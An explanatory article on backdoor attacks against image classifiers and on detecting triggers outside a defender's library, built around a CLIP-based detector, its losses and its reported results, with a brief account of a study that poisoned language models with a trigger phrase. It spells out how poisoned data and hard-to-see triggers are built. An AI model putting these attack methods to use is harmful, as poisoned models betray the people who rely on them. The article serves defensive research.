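# Detecting backdoor triggers that are not in the defender's library

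## What a backdoor trigger is and when it counts as new

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. It then gives the target label, an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Backdoors are hard to notice because people usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on ordinary test data, which contains no triggers. Some detectors learn from a trigger library, a set of trigger types for which the defender has labelled examples. An attacker can use a trigger that is in nobody's library. Whether a defender can still detect it depends partly on how much it differs from the triggers in the library and partly on what counts as detecting it.

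The best-known way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on a collection of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The researchers added an image of a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note) to photographs of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limits. Networks trained on the mixture scored between 87.1% and 90.2% on clean signs, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, but they classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

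One line of algebra describes the pasting. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

x' = (1 − β) ⊙ x + β ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, an array of numbers with C colour channels, width W and height H, and x' is the poisoned image. The trigger pattern t and the mask β are arrays of the same size as x, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A mask entry of 1 replaces the original value with the trigger's, and a 0 leaves the original value unchanged. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and a white 3-by-3 square in the corner overwrites 27 of them. With mask values between 0 and 1, the same formula blends the trigger in as a semi-transparent layer.

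The attacker usually changes the label as well. In an all-to-one attack, every poisoned image gets the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the new label depends on the original one. For example, a handwritten 3 is labeled 4, and a 4 is labeled 5.

### Trigger families

Triggers made by the same procedure form a family. A patch is a small block of pixels in a fixed place, like the yellow square. Scattered pixels are a few isolated points with unusual values. The smallest trigger Gu and his co-authors tried was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. A watermark is a logo or lettering across the picture.

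Faint optimised noise changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, start from random noise n₀ and adjust it to a pattern n that minimises

θ ‖A(n) − c·A(n₀)‖₂ + λ ‖n‖ₚ

A(n) is the activation that the noise produces in a chosen neuron near the network's output, and θ and λ are weights. The left-hand term shrinks as that activation approaches c times its starting value (they used c = 10). The strong activation gives the network an internal signal to associate with the target label. The right-hand term keeps the noise inconspicuous. With p = 2, it penalises the noise's overall strength, which produces a faint haze. With p = 0, it penalises the number of changed pixels, so the procedure freezes the least useful pixels one by one until only a small set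 remains. Detection studies label the two results "l2-inv" and "l0-inv". Stein and colleagues test their 2024 detector on these two triggers, a square and a pixel trigger from BadNets, and a square and a watermark from the Trojaning attack, an earlier method that also designs its pattern to activate particular neurons.

A warp bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, so the patch formula does not describe it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) lay a coarse grid of control points over the image (4 by 4 in their experiments), shift each point by a small random amount, and interpolate between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. They apply the same displacement to every poisoned image. When they asked people to pick out the altered images, 38.6% of the warped ones passed as genuine, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch.

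An input-dependent trigger is a pattern that a second network computes separately for each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), the pattern made for one image does not work on another. Nguyen and Tran enforced this during training by putting patterns made for other images on some pictures and keeping the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, images with their own pattern got the target label 99.32% of the time, while images with another image's pattern got their correct label 88.16% of the time.

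Ordinary objects can also be triggers, with no need to edit the picture. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, tape, temporary tattoos or earrings, and poisoned face-recognition networks with the photographs. With six of the seven objects, one common network identified the wearer as the person the attacker chose at least 98% of the time. The rate for clip-on earrings was 69%, because face recognition depends little on the edge of the face. In text, the trigger is a word or phrase. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives examples with the innocuous word "completely" and with the meaningless string "tq", which makes a poisoned model label a sentence as negative.

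Backdoors differ in which inputs the trigger works on, as well as in how the trigger looks. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) distinguishes three cases. A universal trigger works on any image. A source-specific backdoor uses one shared pattern that works only on images of a certain class. A sample-specific backdoor uses a different pattern for each image, as in the input-dependent attack above.

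### Where a defender can look

In both of their papers, Nguyen and Tran sort defences by when the defender steps in. A defender who holds the training data can compare thousands of images and labels, and may notice a cluster of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". However, some attackers poison only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. A customer who receives a finished model from a third party usually has no training data to examine.

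A defender who screens inputs while the model is in use has the suspect image, including any trigger, and can query the model with altered copies of it. The STRIP method, for example, overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the prediction changes. It should change for an ordinary image but tends to stay the same for a poisoned one. But images arrive one at a time, and the defender must judge each one before the model acts on it.

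A defender who has only the finished model can read its weights and run a few clean images through it, but has no example of the trigger. The defender has to recover the pattern from the model itself, for instance through trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to reconstruct a possible trigger.

Wenger and colleagues tested existing defences in all three positions against their physical triggers: Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering on the training data, STRIP on the inputs, and Neural Cleanse on the model. None of the four performed as expected. The researchers explain that these methods only work if clean and poisoned inputs cause visibly different activity inside the network, which they do not when the trigger is sunglasses or a bandana. Applying a defence in a different position therefore does not help if its assumptions about the trigger are wrong.

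### CLIP, embeddings and prompt tuning

Some detectors examine only the image, not the suspect model, so they can scan a training set before use and screen inputs afterwards. The 2024 detector of Stein and colleagues does this with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its description.

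The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. To sort a photograph into "dog" or "cat", one embeds the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes whichever is more similar to the picture.

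Prompt tuning avoids having to choose an English phrase to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones, since no one knows which phrase works best. Stein and colleagues begin with the three vectors that stand for the words "a photo of" and append either "clean" or "backdoored". The text encoder turns the two phrases into embeddings T₁ and T₂. They scale all embeddings to length 1, so that the dot product is the cosine, and give an image with embedding I the scores 100 × (I · T₁) and 100 × (I · T₂). Training adjusts the three starting vectors until labelled images score higher for the correct phrase, while both encoders stay frozen. The factor of 100 magnifies small gaps. For example, similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 become scores of 25 and 23, which the training procedure converts to probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

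This takes little compute because there are only three short vectors to learn. It also limits detection, since no choice of prompt will reveal a trigger that leaves the image embedding almost unchanged.

### Degrees of novelty

Papers in this field use "unseen" in several senses. The weakest sense is a known trigger on a new image, such as the same yellow square on a stop sign photo that was not in the detector's training data. Any working detector must handle this case, and an ordinary test set measures whether it does.

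A known trigger can also appear on a new kind of object. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, DBOM, whose training data has square patches only on stop signs and pixel noise only on speed-limit signs. The attacker then puts the square patch on a yield sign. The experiments combine six triggers and a clean condition with 43 classes of traffic sign, giving 301 combinations, some of which are held out of training. DBOM's "unseen" results are for these held-out combinations, so the trigger itself is always in the library.

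In a variant, the attacker keeps the procedure but changes a setting such as position, size, colour or pattern. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes attacks whose triggers vary by design in their values and their position in the input. Not every variant works as a trigger, however. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues found that a backdoor trained with one fixed trigger becomes far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs at use. Attackers can also make a backdoor narrower on purpose. Nguyen and Tran trained their warping networks to ignore every warp except the chosen one, and on CIFAR-10 those networks still classified 93.55% of randomly warped images correctly. Of two warps made by the same procedure, one can therefore activate the backdoor while the other does not, even though a detector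 that looks only at images might reasonably treat them as the same.

The hardest case is a new family, where the procedure is absent from the library. For example, a detector trained on patches and noise might have to detect a warp or a pair of sunglasses. Researchers usually approximate this case with a held-out trigger test, in which they train on all trigger types but one and test on the one left out. How new that type is depends on which types remain in training. If l0-inv is left out of the six triggers above, the BadNets pixel trigger remains, and both consist of a few altered pixels. If the Trojan square is left out, the BadNets square remains. Results from such a test therefore fall somewhere between detecting a variant and detecting a new family. The six triggers also include no warps, input-dependent patterns or physical objects.

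### Three tasks and how to score them

"Discovering" a trigger can mean three different tasks. Raising an alarm means marking an image or a model as suspicious. This needs only a yes-or-no output, and it is called zero-shot detection when the detector had no example of the trigger in training. Isolating the pattern means recovering what the attacker added, which is the mask β and pattern t for a patch, the displacement field for a warp, or the exact word for a text trigger. Naming a new type means recognising that a group of flagged images share one trigger that matches nothing in the library, so the defender can add it as a new entry. Full trigger discovery requires both isolating the pattern and naming the type.

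A detector can do one of these tasks well and be unable to do the others. The tuned prompts "clean" and "backdoored" can flag the presence of a trigger but do not locate it. DBOM identifies the trigger, but only from its list, and Stein and colleagues leave the discovery of entirely novel patterns to future work.

Most published metrics measure how well a detector flags poisoned images. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. All three depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an image, and lowering it raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate,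 and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Precision depends on something the detector does not control, namely how common poison is. If a fraction π of the images is poisoned, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

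A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 83% when 5% of the data is poisoned, the lowest poisoning rate in one of the 2025 experiments of Stein and colleagues. When one image in a thousand is poisoned, precision falls to about 9%, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC are unchanged.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a small number of poisoned documents could make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 documents were enough for every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic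 cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

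## How a detector built on a trigger library works

DBOM, short for Disentangled Backdoor-Object Modeling, scans a training set before anyone trains a model on it. For each image, it identifies the object and the trigger, if there is one. Stein and colleagues gave it a library of the same six triggers they used for their 2024 detector, with "clean" as a seventh label. DBOM treats an image as poisoned if it assigns any trigger label other than "clean". The seven labels make 70 trigger–object pairs with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 301 with the classes of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs.

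Naming the object helps the detector learn the patch and the sign separately, which should keep it from treating "stop sign with a square" as a single thing and missing the square on other objects. The name also lets the defender repair the data. If an attacker has labelled a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, DBOM can identify the stop sign, and the defender can correct the label instead of discarding the image.

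DBOM's design comes from compositional zero-shot learning, the study of how a model can recognise new combinations of familiar parts, such as an old tiger after training on old cats and young tigers. *Visual Adaptive Prompting for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model called VAPS for this task. DBOM reuses most of VAPS, with triggers in place of attributes such as "old" or "wet".

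### From an image to a pair

The input in this example is a photograph of a yield sign with the BadNets square in one corner. The training set contained this square only on other signs. The scores are invented, but the steps are DBOM's.

CLIP's frozen image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, f_v. DBOM has a repository of 20 learnable prompts, each paired with a learnable key. It computes the cosine similarity between f_v and every key and picks the two most similar keys, say key 4 at 0.41 and key 11 at 0.33. It then averages their prompts into one representation, f_ret. Stein and colleagues intend one of the two prompts to match the trigger and the other to match the object, but they do not explain how the procedure decides which is which.

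All triggers and objects share the repository's 20 prompts, so the repository is not a list of triggers. GTSRB has 7 trigger labels and 43 objects, which make 301 trigger–object pairs, but 20 prompts form only 190 different pairs, too few to give each answer its own. VAPS shares its prompts even more heavily, with 30 of them for 115 attributes and 245 objects on one of its benchmarks. No entry in the repository has a label such as "Trojan watermark". DBOM gets the names of the triggers from its text prompts, and that list of names limits its answers.

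On the text side, DBOM starts with three learnable vectors, as the 2024 detector does. A small two-layer network, the prefix adapter, computes a shift from the image embedding,

φ(f_v) = W₂ · max(0, W₁ f_v + b₁) + b₂

and DBOM adds this shift to the three vectors, so every image gets its own prefix. Stein and colleagues motivate the idea in the VAPS paper with the word "wet", which looks different on a cat and on an apple. DBOM then appends the names of a trigger and an object to the prefix, and CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the phrase into an embedding f_t. It needs such a phrase for every candidate pair: "BadNets square, yield", "clean, yield", "BadNets square, stop" and so on through the list.

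Next comes cross-attention, a standard operation that mixes one set of features according to how well they match another:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The query Q comes from the text embedding, the key K and the value V come from the image features, and d is their dimension. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in the repository.) The product QKᵀ measures how well each image feature matches the phrase, and the softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. The result, f_t→v, is a mixture of the features in V, weighted towards whatever the phrase describes. The phrases "BadNets square, yield" and "clean, yield" can therefore produce different mixtures from the same photograph.

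DBOM scores each candidate by the dot product of f_v and f_t→v and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(t, o | x) = exp(f_v · f_t→v) / Σ exp(f_v · f_t→v)

Here t is the trigger, o is the object and x is the image. The sum runs over the candidate pairs. Suppose "BadNets square, yield" scores 24, "Trojan square, yield" 22, "BadNets square, stop" 21 and "clean, yield" 20, and the other 297 pairs score far lower. The top pair gets a probability of about 83%, so DBOM reports a BadNets square on a yield sign. It was not trained on that pair, but it learned about the square from other signs and about yield signs from other images.

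It is unclear what the retrieved prompts contribute at this last step. The formula for the final choice does not contain f_ret, but the caption of the architecture diagram describes final scores that also compare f_ret with the text embedding. The VAPS paper has a similar ambiguity, because the prediction is based on the retrieval probability in its overview but on a different probability in its formula. If the formulas are right, the repository affects DBOM only during training. It may still be useful there, since when Stein and colleagues removed the repository from VAPS, its main score fell from 40.1 to 36.0 on a set of shoe photographs and from 21.2 to 20.8 on a larger set of everyday objects.

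### The losses

Training adjusts the prompts, keys, prefix and adapter, together with the layers that combine image and text, to reduce a weighted sum of losses:

L = L_ret + λ₁(L_tri + L_obj) + λ₂ L_sp + λ_vis L_vis

All but the last are cross-entropy losses, which are small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. L_sp applies this to the pair probabilities above, and L_ret applies it to probabilities computed from f_ret and f_t. L_tri and L_obj apply it to the trigger and the object separately. For these two losses, DBOM averages scores so that the score for "BadNets square" reflects all the pairs that include it. During training, the sums in the pair probabilities cover only the pairs that occur in the training data.

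L_vis is new in DBOM. Its purpose is to make one retrieved key specialise in triggers and the other in objects, and it is the sum of two terms. For each image, the separation loss is

−log [ exp(cos(f_v, a_trig)) / (exp(cos(f_v, a_trig)) + exp(cos(f_v, a_obj))) ]

where a_trig and a_obj are the two retrieved keys. It falls as the image becomes more similar to the trigger key than to the object key. The pressure is mild, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two similarities are equal, about 0.60 when the trigger key leads by 0.2, and never below 0.13. Stein and colleagues favour the trigger key on purpose, since catching poisoned images is the main goal.

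The diversity loss should keep the two keys apart. Stein and colleagues write that it penalises excessive similarity between them, but the formula they print is

max(0, 0.5 − cos(a_trig, a_obj))

The printed formula does the opposite of its stated aim. Two nearly identical keys with a cosine of 0.9 get no penalty, while keys at right angles get a penalty of 0.5 and opposite keys get 1.5. To achieve the stated aim, the subtraction would have to be reversed, as in max(0, cos(a_trig, a_obj) − 0.5). The preprint and the publisher's web version have the same formula as the journal's PDF, so a typesetting error in one version cannot explain the mismatch. VAPS has no such loss to compare it with.

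One ablation experiment varied λ_vis, the weight on L_vis, to test what that loss contributes. Performance was lowest with L_vis switched off and peaked at a weight of 0.5. But λ_vis scales both terms of L_vis together, so the gain could come entirely from the separation loss. If the code matches the printed formula, training pulls dissimilar keys together, and the paper's account of how DBOM separates triggers from objects is wrong in this respect. If the code instead uses the sign the text implies, only the formula is wrong.

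### What the "unseen" scores measure

In the standard test for compositional zero-shot learning, the researcher lists all combinations of attributes and objects, trains a model on some of them, and tests it on a mixture of those and unseen combinations. Every attribute and every object occurs somewhere in training. Nayak, Yu and Bach (2022), in *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, point out that earlier work typically tested only such new pairings of known attributes and objects. DBOM's test on held-out pairs follows this pattern.

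Nayak and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they left some attributes of shoes out of training. The missing attributes were still on the list of possible answers, and CLIP already had representations of their names from its original training. A defender can't list an unrecorded trigger in the same way, because they have no name for it.

The standard test is harder when researchers leave more pairs out of training. On the shoe benchmark, 83 of 192 possible pairs occur in training. Stein and colleagues do not report how many of DBOM's 301 pairs they used in training. If they left out only a few, each trigger appeared in training on nearly every kind of sign, and recognising it on one more would be fairly easy.

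The table compares DBOM with two simpler ways of adapting CLIP. CoOp learns only the prefix of the text prompt and keeps CLIP's own representations of the trigger and object names. CSP, by Nayak and colleagues, keeps the prefix fixed and learns a vector for each trigger and each object. All results are percentages and use ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model in the experiments.

| Dataset | Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Trigger | Object | Harmonic mean | AUC |
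|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CoOp | 65.64 | 67.81 | 46.31 | 92.69 | 47.47 | 35.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | CSP | 70.28 | 77.81 | 63.34 | 95.28 | 62.23 | 50.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBOM | 96.90 | 98.15 | 98.80 | 95.20 | 94.19 | 93.07 |
| GTSRB | CoOp | 28.26 | 28.95 | 37.26 | 35.59 | 11.59 | 4.95 |
| GTSRB | CSP | 57.34 | 77.86 | 65.27 | 76.85 | 51.07 | 38.03 |
| GTSRB | DBOM | 96.89 | 96.88 | 98.15 | 95.00 | 93.94 | 92.29 |

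The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, yet DBOM's reported harmonic mean on GTSRB, 93.94, is below both of its accuracies, 96.89 and 96.88, and CoOp's 11.59 is far below both 28.26 and 28.95. The usual protocol for these tests explains the gap. Models trained on seen pairs tend to score them higher than unseen pairs, so researchers add a constant, the bias, to the scores of all unseen pairs and vary it. Accuracy on seen pairs is highest at a bias of minus infinity, where the model never picks an unseen pair, and accuracy on unseen pairs is highest at plus infinity, where it picks only unseen pairs. Varying the bias between these extremes traces out a curve along which accuracy on one group falls as accuracy on the other rises.

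According to Nayak and colleagues, the seen and unseen scores come from the two ends of this curve, and the harmonic mean comes from the best single point along it. AUC is the area under the curve. No single setting achieves both the seen and unseen scores, so the harmonic mean of those two scores can differ from the reported one. *Learning Attention as Disentangler for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2023) and *MSCI* (2025) derive the same four measures from one such curve, though *MSCI* reverses the sign of the bias.

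The DBOM paper does not mention a bias, but Stein and colleagues describe the same curve in the VAPS paper, and DBOM's numbers fit it. The curve cannot rise above the best accuracy on either axis, so the area under it is at most the product of the two. On GTSRB that product is 0.9689 × 0.9688, or 93.9%, and DBOM's AUC is 92.29%. The AUC is within this limit in every row of the table and in the rows for DBOM with smaller CLIP models, so the harmonic means are very probably correct.

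Under this protocol, DBOM can score higher on unseen pairs than on seen ones because its unseen score comes from the end of the curve where it chooses only among unseen pairs, which can be a shorter list. A defender cannot use both ends of the curve at once, because nobody knows in advance which images carry a familiar pair. The harmonic mean of about 94% better indicates what one fixed setting can achieve, although it assumes the best possible choice of bias.

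Unlike AUROC, this AUC measures how often the model names the correct pair, so a wrong object lowers the score even when the trigger is right. In the errors Stein and colleagues show, DBOM mistakes a cat for a dog, an airplane for a bird and a blurred 30 km/h sign for a "no vehicles" sign, but gets the trigger right each time. These mistakes don't matter if the aim is to find poisoned images.

Trigger accuracy is closer to what a defender needs, but it is not a detection rate either, because "clean" is only one of seven labels. The researchers made six poisoned copies of every clean image. If the test set has the same proportions, one image in seven is clean, and DBOM's 1.85% trigger error rate on GTSRB could in principle correspond to a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero, if every error confuses one trigger with another, to 13%, if every error is a clean image labeled as poisoned.

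Even so, DBOM beats the simpler methods by a wide margin, leading CSP by 43 AUC points on CIFAR-10 and 54 on GTSRB. VAPS, which has a very similar design, beat CSP by only 2 to 7 points on its three benchmarks of ordinary attributes and objects. The contrast suggests that naming a trigger is especially hard for methods that change only the text prompt. It does not establish which part of DBOM accounts for its lead, since no published experiment tests DBOM without the cross-attention or without the whole repository.

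### Tests at realistic poisoning rates

In a second experiment, closer to real use, Stein and colleagues mixed poisoned images into clean data at rates of 5%, 10% and 15% and compared DBOM with three other filters. VisionGuard compares a network's outputs for an image and for a transformed copy of it. Deep k-NN checks an image's label against those of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. HOLMES combines several separately trained detectors.

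DBOM had the highest recall in all six comparisons. At 5% poisoning on GTSRB, it found 98.49% of the poisoned images, compared with 89.13% for Deep k-NN, 57.07% for VisionGuard and 35.56% for HOLMES. On CIFAR-10 at the same rate, the figures were 97.23%, 76.19%, 48.57% and 80.00%, in the same order. Deep k-NN and HOLMES wrongly flagged fewer clean images, with a precision of 100% in most of the tests.

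The comparison favours DBOM, which learned from labelled examples of these same six triggers. VisionGuard and Deep k-NN, as described, use no trigger library. The other filters were also designed for different purposes. VisionGuard and HOLMES target adversarial inputs, which fool an ordinary model without poisoning, and Deep k-NN targets poisoned images with correct labels. The results show that a library helps against the triggers in it, but do not measure performance against others.

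DBOM's figures in this experiment are also inconsistent with each other. Once the poisoning rate π, the recall r and the precision p are known, they determine the accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − r) − πr(1 − p)/p

Accuracy is the share of images left after subtracting the poisoned images that the detector missed and the clean images that it flagged. At 5% poisoning on GTSRB, DBOM's recall of 98.49% and precision of 98.83% imply errors on only 0.13% of all images, so accuracy should be about 99.9%, but the reported figure is 98.36%. The other five results have the same inconsistency.

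| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Recall | Precision | Reported accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 5% | 98.49 | 98.83 | 98.36 | 99.87 |
| GTSRB | 10% | 95.52 | 98.21 | 98.05 | 99.38 |
| GTSRB | 15% | 98.19 | 98.28 | 97.86 | 99.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 97.23 | 98.86 | 97.86 | 99.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.79 | 99.05 | 98.80 | 99.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 97.58 | 98.06 | 97.58 | 99.35 |

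The formula reproduces every accuracy for the other methods, to within a tenth of a percentage point for VisionGuard and Deep k-NN and within one point for HOLMES. DBOM's row apparently uses a different definition for at least one of the measures.

Neither of two possible explanations fully accounts for the gap. The first is that "accuracy" for DBOM requires the right trigger name as well as the right verdict. At 5% poisoning on GTSRB, DBOM would then have to misname about 30% of the poisoned images, which is hard to reconcile with a trigger accuracy of 98%. The second is that recall and precision are averages over clean and poisoned images together. If the average is weighted by the size of each group, recall equals accuracy. The reported recall and accuracy are identical or nearly so on CIFAR-10 at 10% and 15% poisoning, but they differ in the other four cases.

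The difference affects the false-alarm rate. If the recall and precision figures are correct, DBOM flags about 0.06% of clean images at the 5% setting on GTSRB. If the recall and accuracy figures are correct, it flags about 1.6%, and its precision is about 76% rather than 98.83%. In a dataset with one poisoned image in a thousand, precision would be about 62% at the first false-alarm rate and about 6% at the second.

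A smaller discrepancy is that recall on GTSRB is described in the text as "consistently exceeding 97%", but is 95.52% in the table at the 10% rate. Another is in an ablation that compares the learnable prefix with the fixed words "a photo of". Its GTSRB results for the complete system differ from the main results, with an AUC of 86.60 instead of 92.29, object accuracy of 89.16 instead of 95.00, and a harmonic mean of 87.50 instead of 93.94. The ablation lists 92.29 as the accuracy on seen pairs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. On CIFAR-10, the two sets of results differ only in the accuracy on unseen pairs (97.34 and 98.15). The ablation may have used a different training run or a smaller CLIP model, but the paper mentions neither.

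Even on the lower figures, DBOM scores far higher than CSP, and its trigger accuracy hardly changes (98.04% and 98.15%). In the same ablation, the image-dependent prefix helped little in finding triggers: on GTSRB it raised trigger accuracy by only 0.28 points, compared with 5.07 points for object accuracy.

Reading the code would resolve most of these questions, including those about the sign of the diversity loss, the role of the retrieved prompts and the definition of accuracy, but the published paper doesn't link to it. Stein and colleagues offer their data on request and promise to release the poisoned images, so they could also answer questions directly. A University of West Florida dissertation, *Integrating Transformers for Cyber Defense Under Unseen and Evolving Threats*, covers zero-shot backdoor detection and may have more details.

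### Why a new trigger gets an old label

None of these corrections would change how DBOM treats a trigger outside its library. Its final step is

(t̂, ô) = the pair (t, o) in P_test with the highest p(t, o | x)

where P_test is a list fixed in advance, and every pair on it has "clean" or one of the six known triggers as its trigger label. If an image carries a seventh trigger, the correct answer is not on the list. DBOM must then either call the image clean, and miss the attack, or assign it a known trigger, in which case it raises a correct alarm under the wrong name. It has no way to report that the trigger is new.

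The probabilities don't show that a trigger is missing from the list either. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If an attacker warps a photograph of a yield sign, the best scores might be 12 for "clean, yield", 9 for "l2-inv, yield" and 8 for "Trojan watermark, yield", which gives "clean, yield" a probability of about 94%. In the earlier example, the correct answer had a score of 24 but a probability of only 83%. DBOM can thus assign a higher probability to its top answer for an image that matches nothing on its list than for one that it recognises.

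CLIP's broad training does not remove this limit. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on internet-scale data frequently gave an object one of the available names even when none was correct. Tuning the models for high recall made precision very low, and vice versa. Adding more names to the list made performance worse. These experiments used ordinary objects, so they do not measure how often DBOM would mislabel a trigger. But DBOM also chooses from a fixed list, and adding names of imagined triggers to it is unlikely to help.

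A defender could try to add an option for images that match no trigger in the library, for example by setting aside those whose best raw score is unusually low. Miller and colleagues evaluated related ideas for objects, including measures of the model's uncertainty and extra embeddings that represent things outside the list. DBOM includes nothing of this kind. Stein and colleagues instead suggest fine-tuning it on a few examples whenever a new trigger appears.

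Someone must first notice the new trigger, and DBOM's labels could make that harder. If DBOM labels warped images "l2-inv", the defender removes them but has no reason to suspect an unrecorded attack. If it labels them "clean", they stay in the training set. The label depends on where the new trigger moves the image's features relative to the clean and poisoned training examples, so it cannot be predicted from the closed list alone. The DBOM paper does not report a test with a trigger left out of training. Stein and colleagues ran such tests on their 2024 detector, which does not need to name the trigger.

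## How well known triggers teach a detector to spot an unseen one

The 2024 detector of Stein and colleagues labels each image either "clean" or "backdoored", so one of its labels is correct for any trigger, recorded or not. Stein and colleagues report that it distinguished clean images from images with an unseen trigger with an average accuracy of 86%. Several of the six triggers in the experiment are closely related, although they describe the six as diverse attack families. The detector did worst on a trigger with few similar ones in its training data.

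### How two labels can cover a new trigger

The detector gives an image with embedding I the scores s₁ = 100 × (I · T₁) for "clean" and s₂ = 100 × (I · T₂) for "backdoored", and the higher one decides. Training tunes the prompt to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled images,

L = −(1/N) Σ log [ exp(s_correct) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) ]

where s_correct is the score of the image's true label. All known triggers share the label "backdoored", so the loss rewards the detector for finding something they have in common.

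After training, T₁ and T₂ are fixed, and the whole decision depends on one number:

s₂ − s₁ = 100 × I · (T₂ − T₁)

The detector flags an image when I · (T₂ − T₁) is positive. T₂ − T₁ is a single direction in CLIP's embedding space, so a trigger is detected if it moves the image's embedding far enough along that direction. For example, suppose a clean photograph has I · (T₂ − T₁) = −0.02. A trigger that adds 0.03 brings it to 0.01, and the detector flags the image, with a probability of about 73% that it is backdoored. A trigger that adds only 0.01 leaves it at −0.01, and the image passes as clean. A new trigger can change the embedding a great deal and still go undetected if the change is at right angles to the direction learned from the known triggers.

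*Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images* (2025), from the same group, lets this direction vary from image to image. A small network, MetaNet, shifts the prefix for each image, much as DBOM's prefix adapter does. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. The three prefix vectors contain 1,536 learnable numbers, and MetaNet adds about 330,000. The extra flexibility could help the detector pick up faint triggers, but it could also make the detector fit the particular triggers in its library. Only a test on triggers outside the library can show which effect is larger.

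### The held-out trigger test

On each dataset, Stein and colleagues ran the held-out trigger test six times, leaving out a different trigger each time. The test sets contain equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, so a detector that labels every image clean scores 50%.

The 2024 detector averaged 86.20% on CIFAR-10 and 86.24% on GTSRB, while the 2025 detector averaged 88.79% and 79.15%. The table gives the 2025 results for each missing trigger, in percent, next to those of ResNet-18, a standard image network. ResNet-18 had the best average of three networks that Stein and colleagues trained for comparison.

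| Trigger left out of training | 2025 detector, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2025 detector, GTSRB | ResNet-18, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 98.41 | 84.52 | 98.49 | 74.40 |
| Trojan square | 98.62 | 75.40 | 97.41 | 87.52 |
| l2-inv | 88.40 | 53.42 | 74.20 | 52.75 |
| l0-inv | 98.05 | 51.17 | 79.98 | 69.29 |
| BadNets square | 83.24 | 50.00 | 69.13 | 50.01 |
| BadNets pixels | 63.03 | 54.29 | 59.71 | 50.02 |
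| Reported average | 88.79 | 61.47 | 79.15 | 64.00 |

The reported averages for the 2025 detector differ slightly from the averages of its individual results, which are 88.29% on CIFAR-10 and 79.82% on GTSRB. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here, and the averages for the comparison networks are correct.

Both versions of the detector score only about 59% to 63% on the scattered BadNets pixels. Stein and colleagues suggest that such pixels resemble sensor noise or natural texture. They also note that MetaNet applies one shift to all three prefix vectors, which keeps it small but may make it miss triggers spread over individual pixels.

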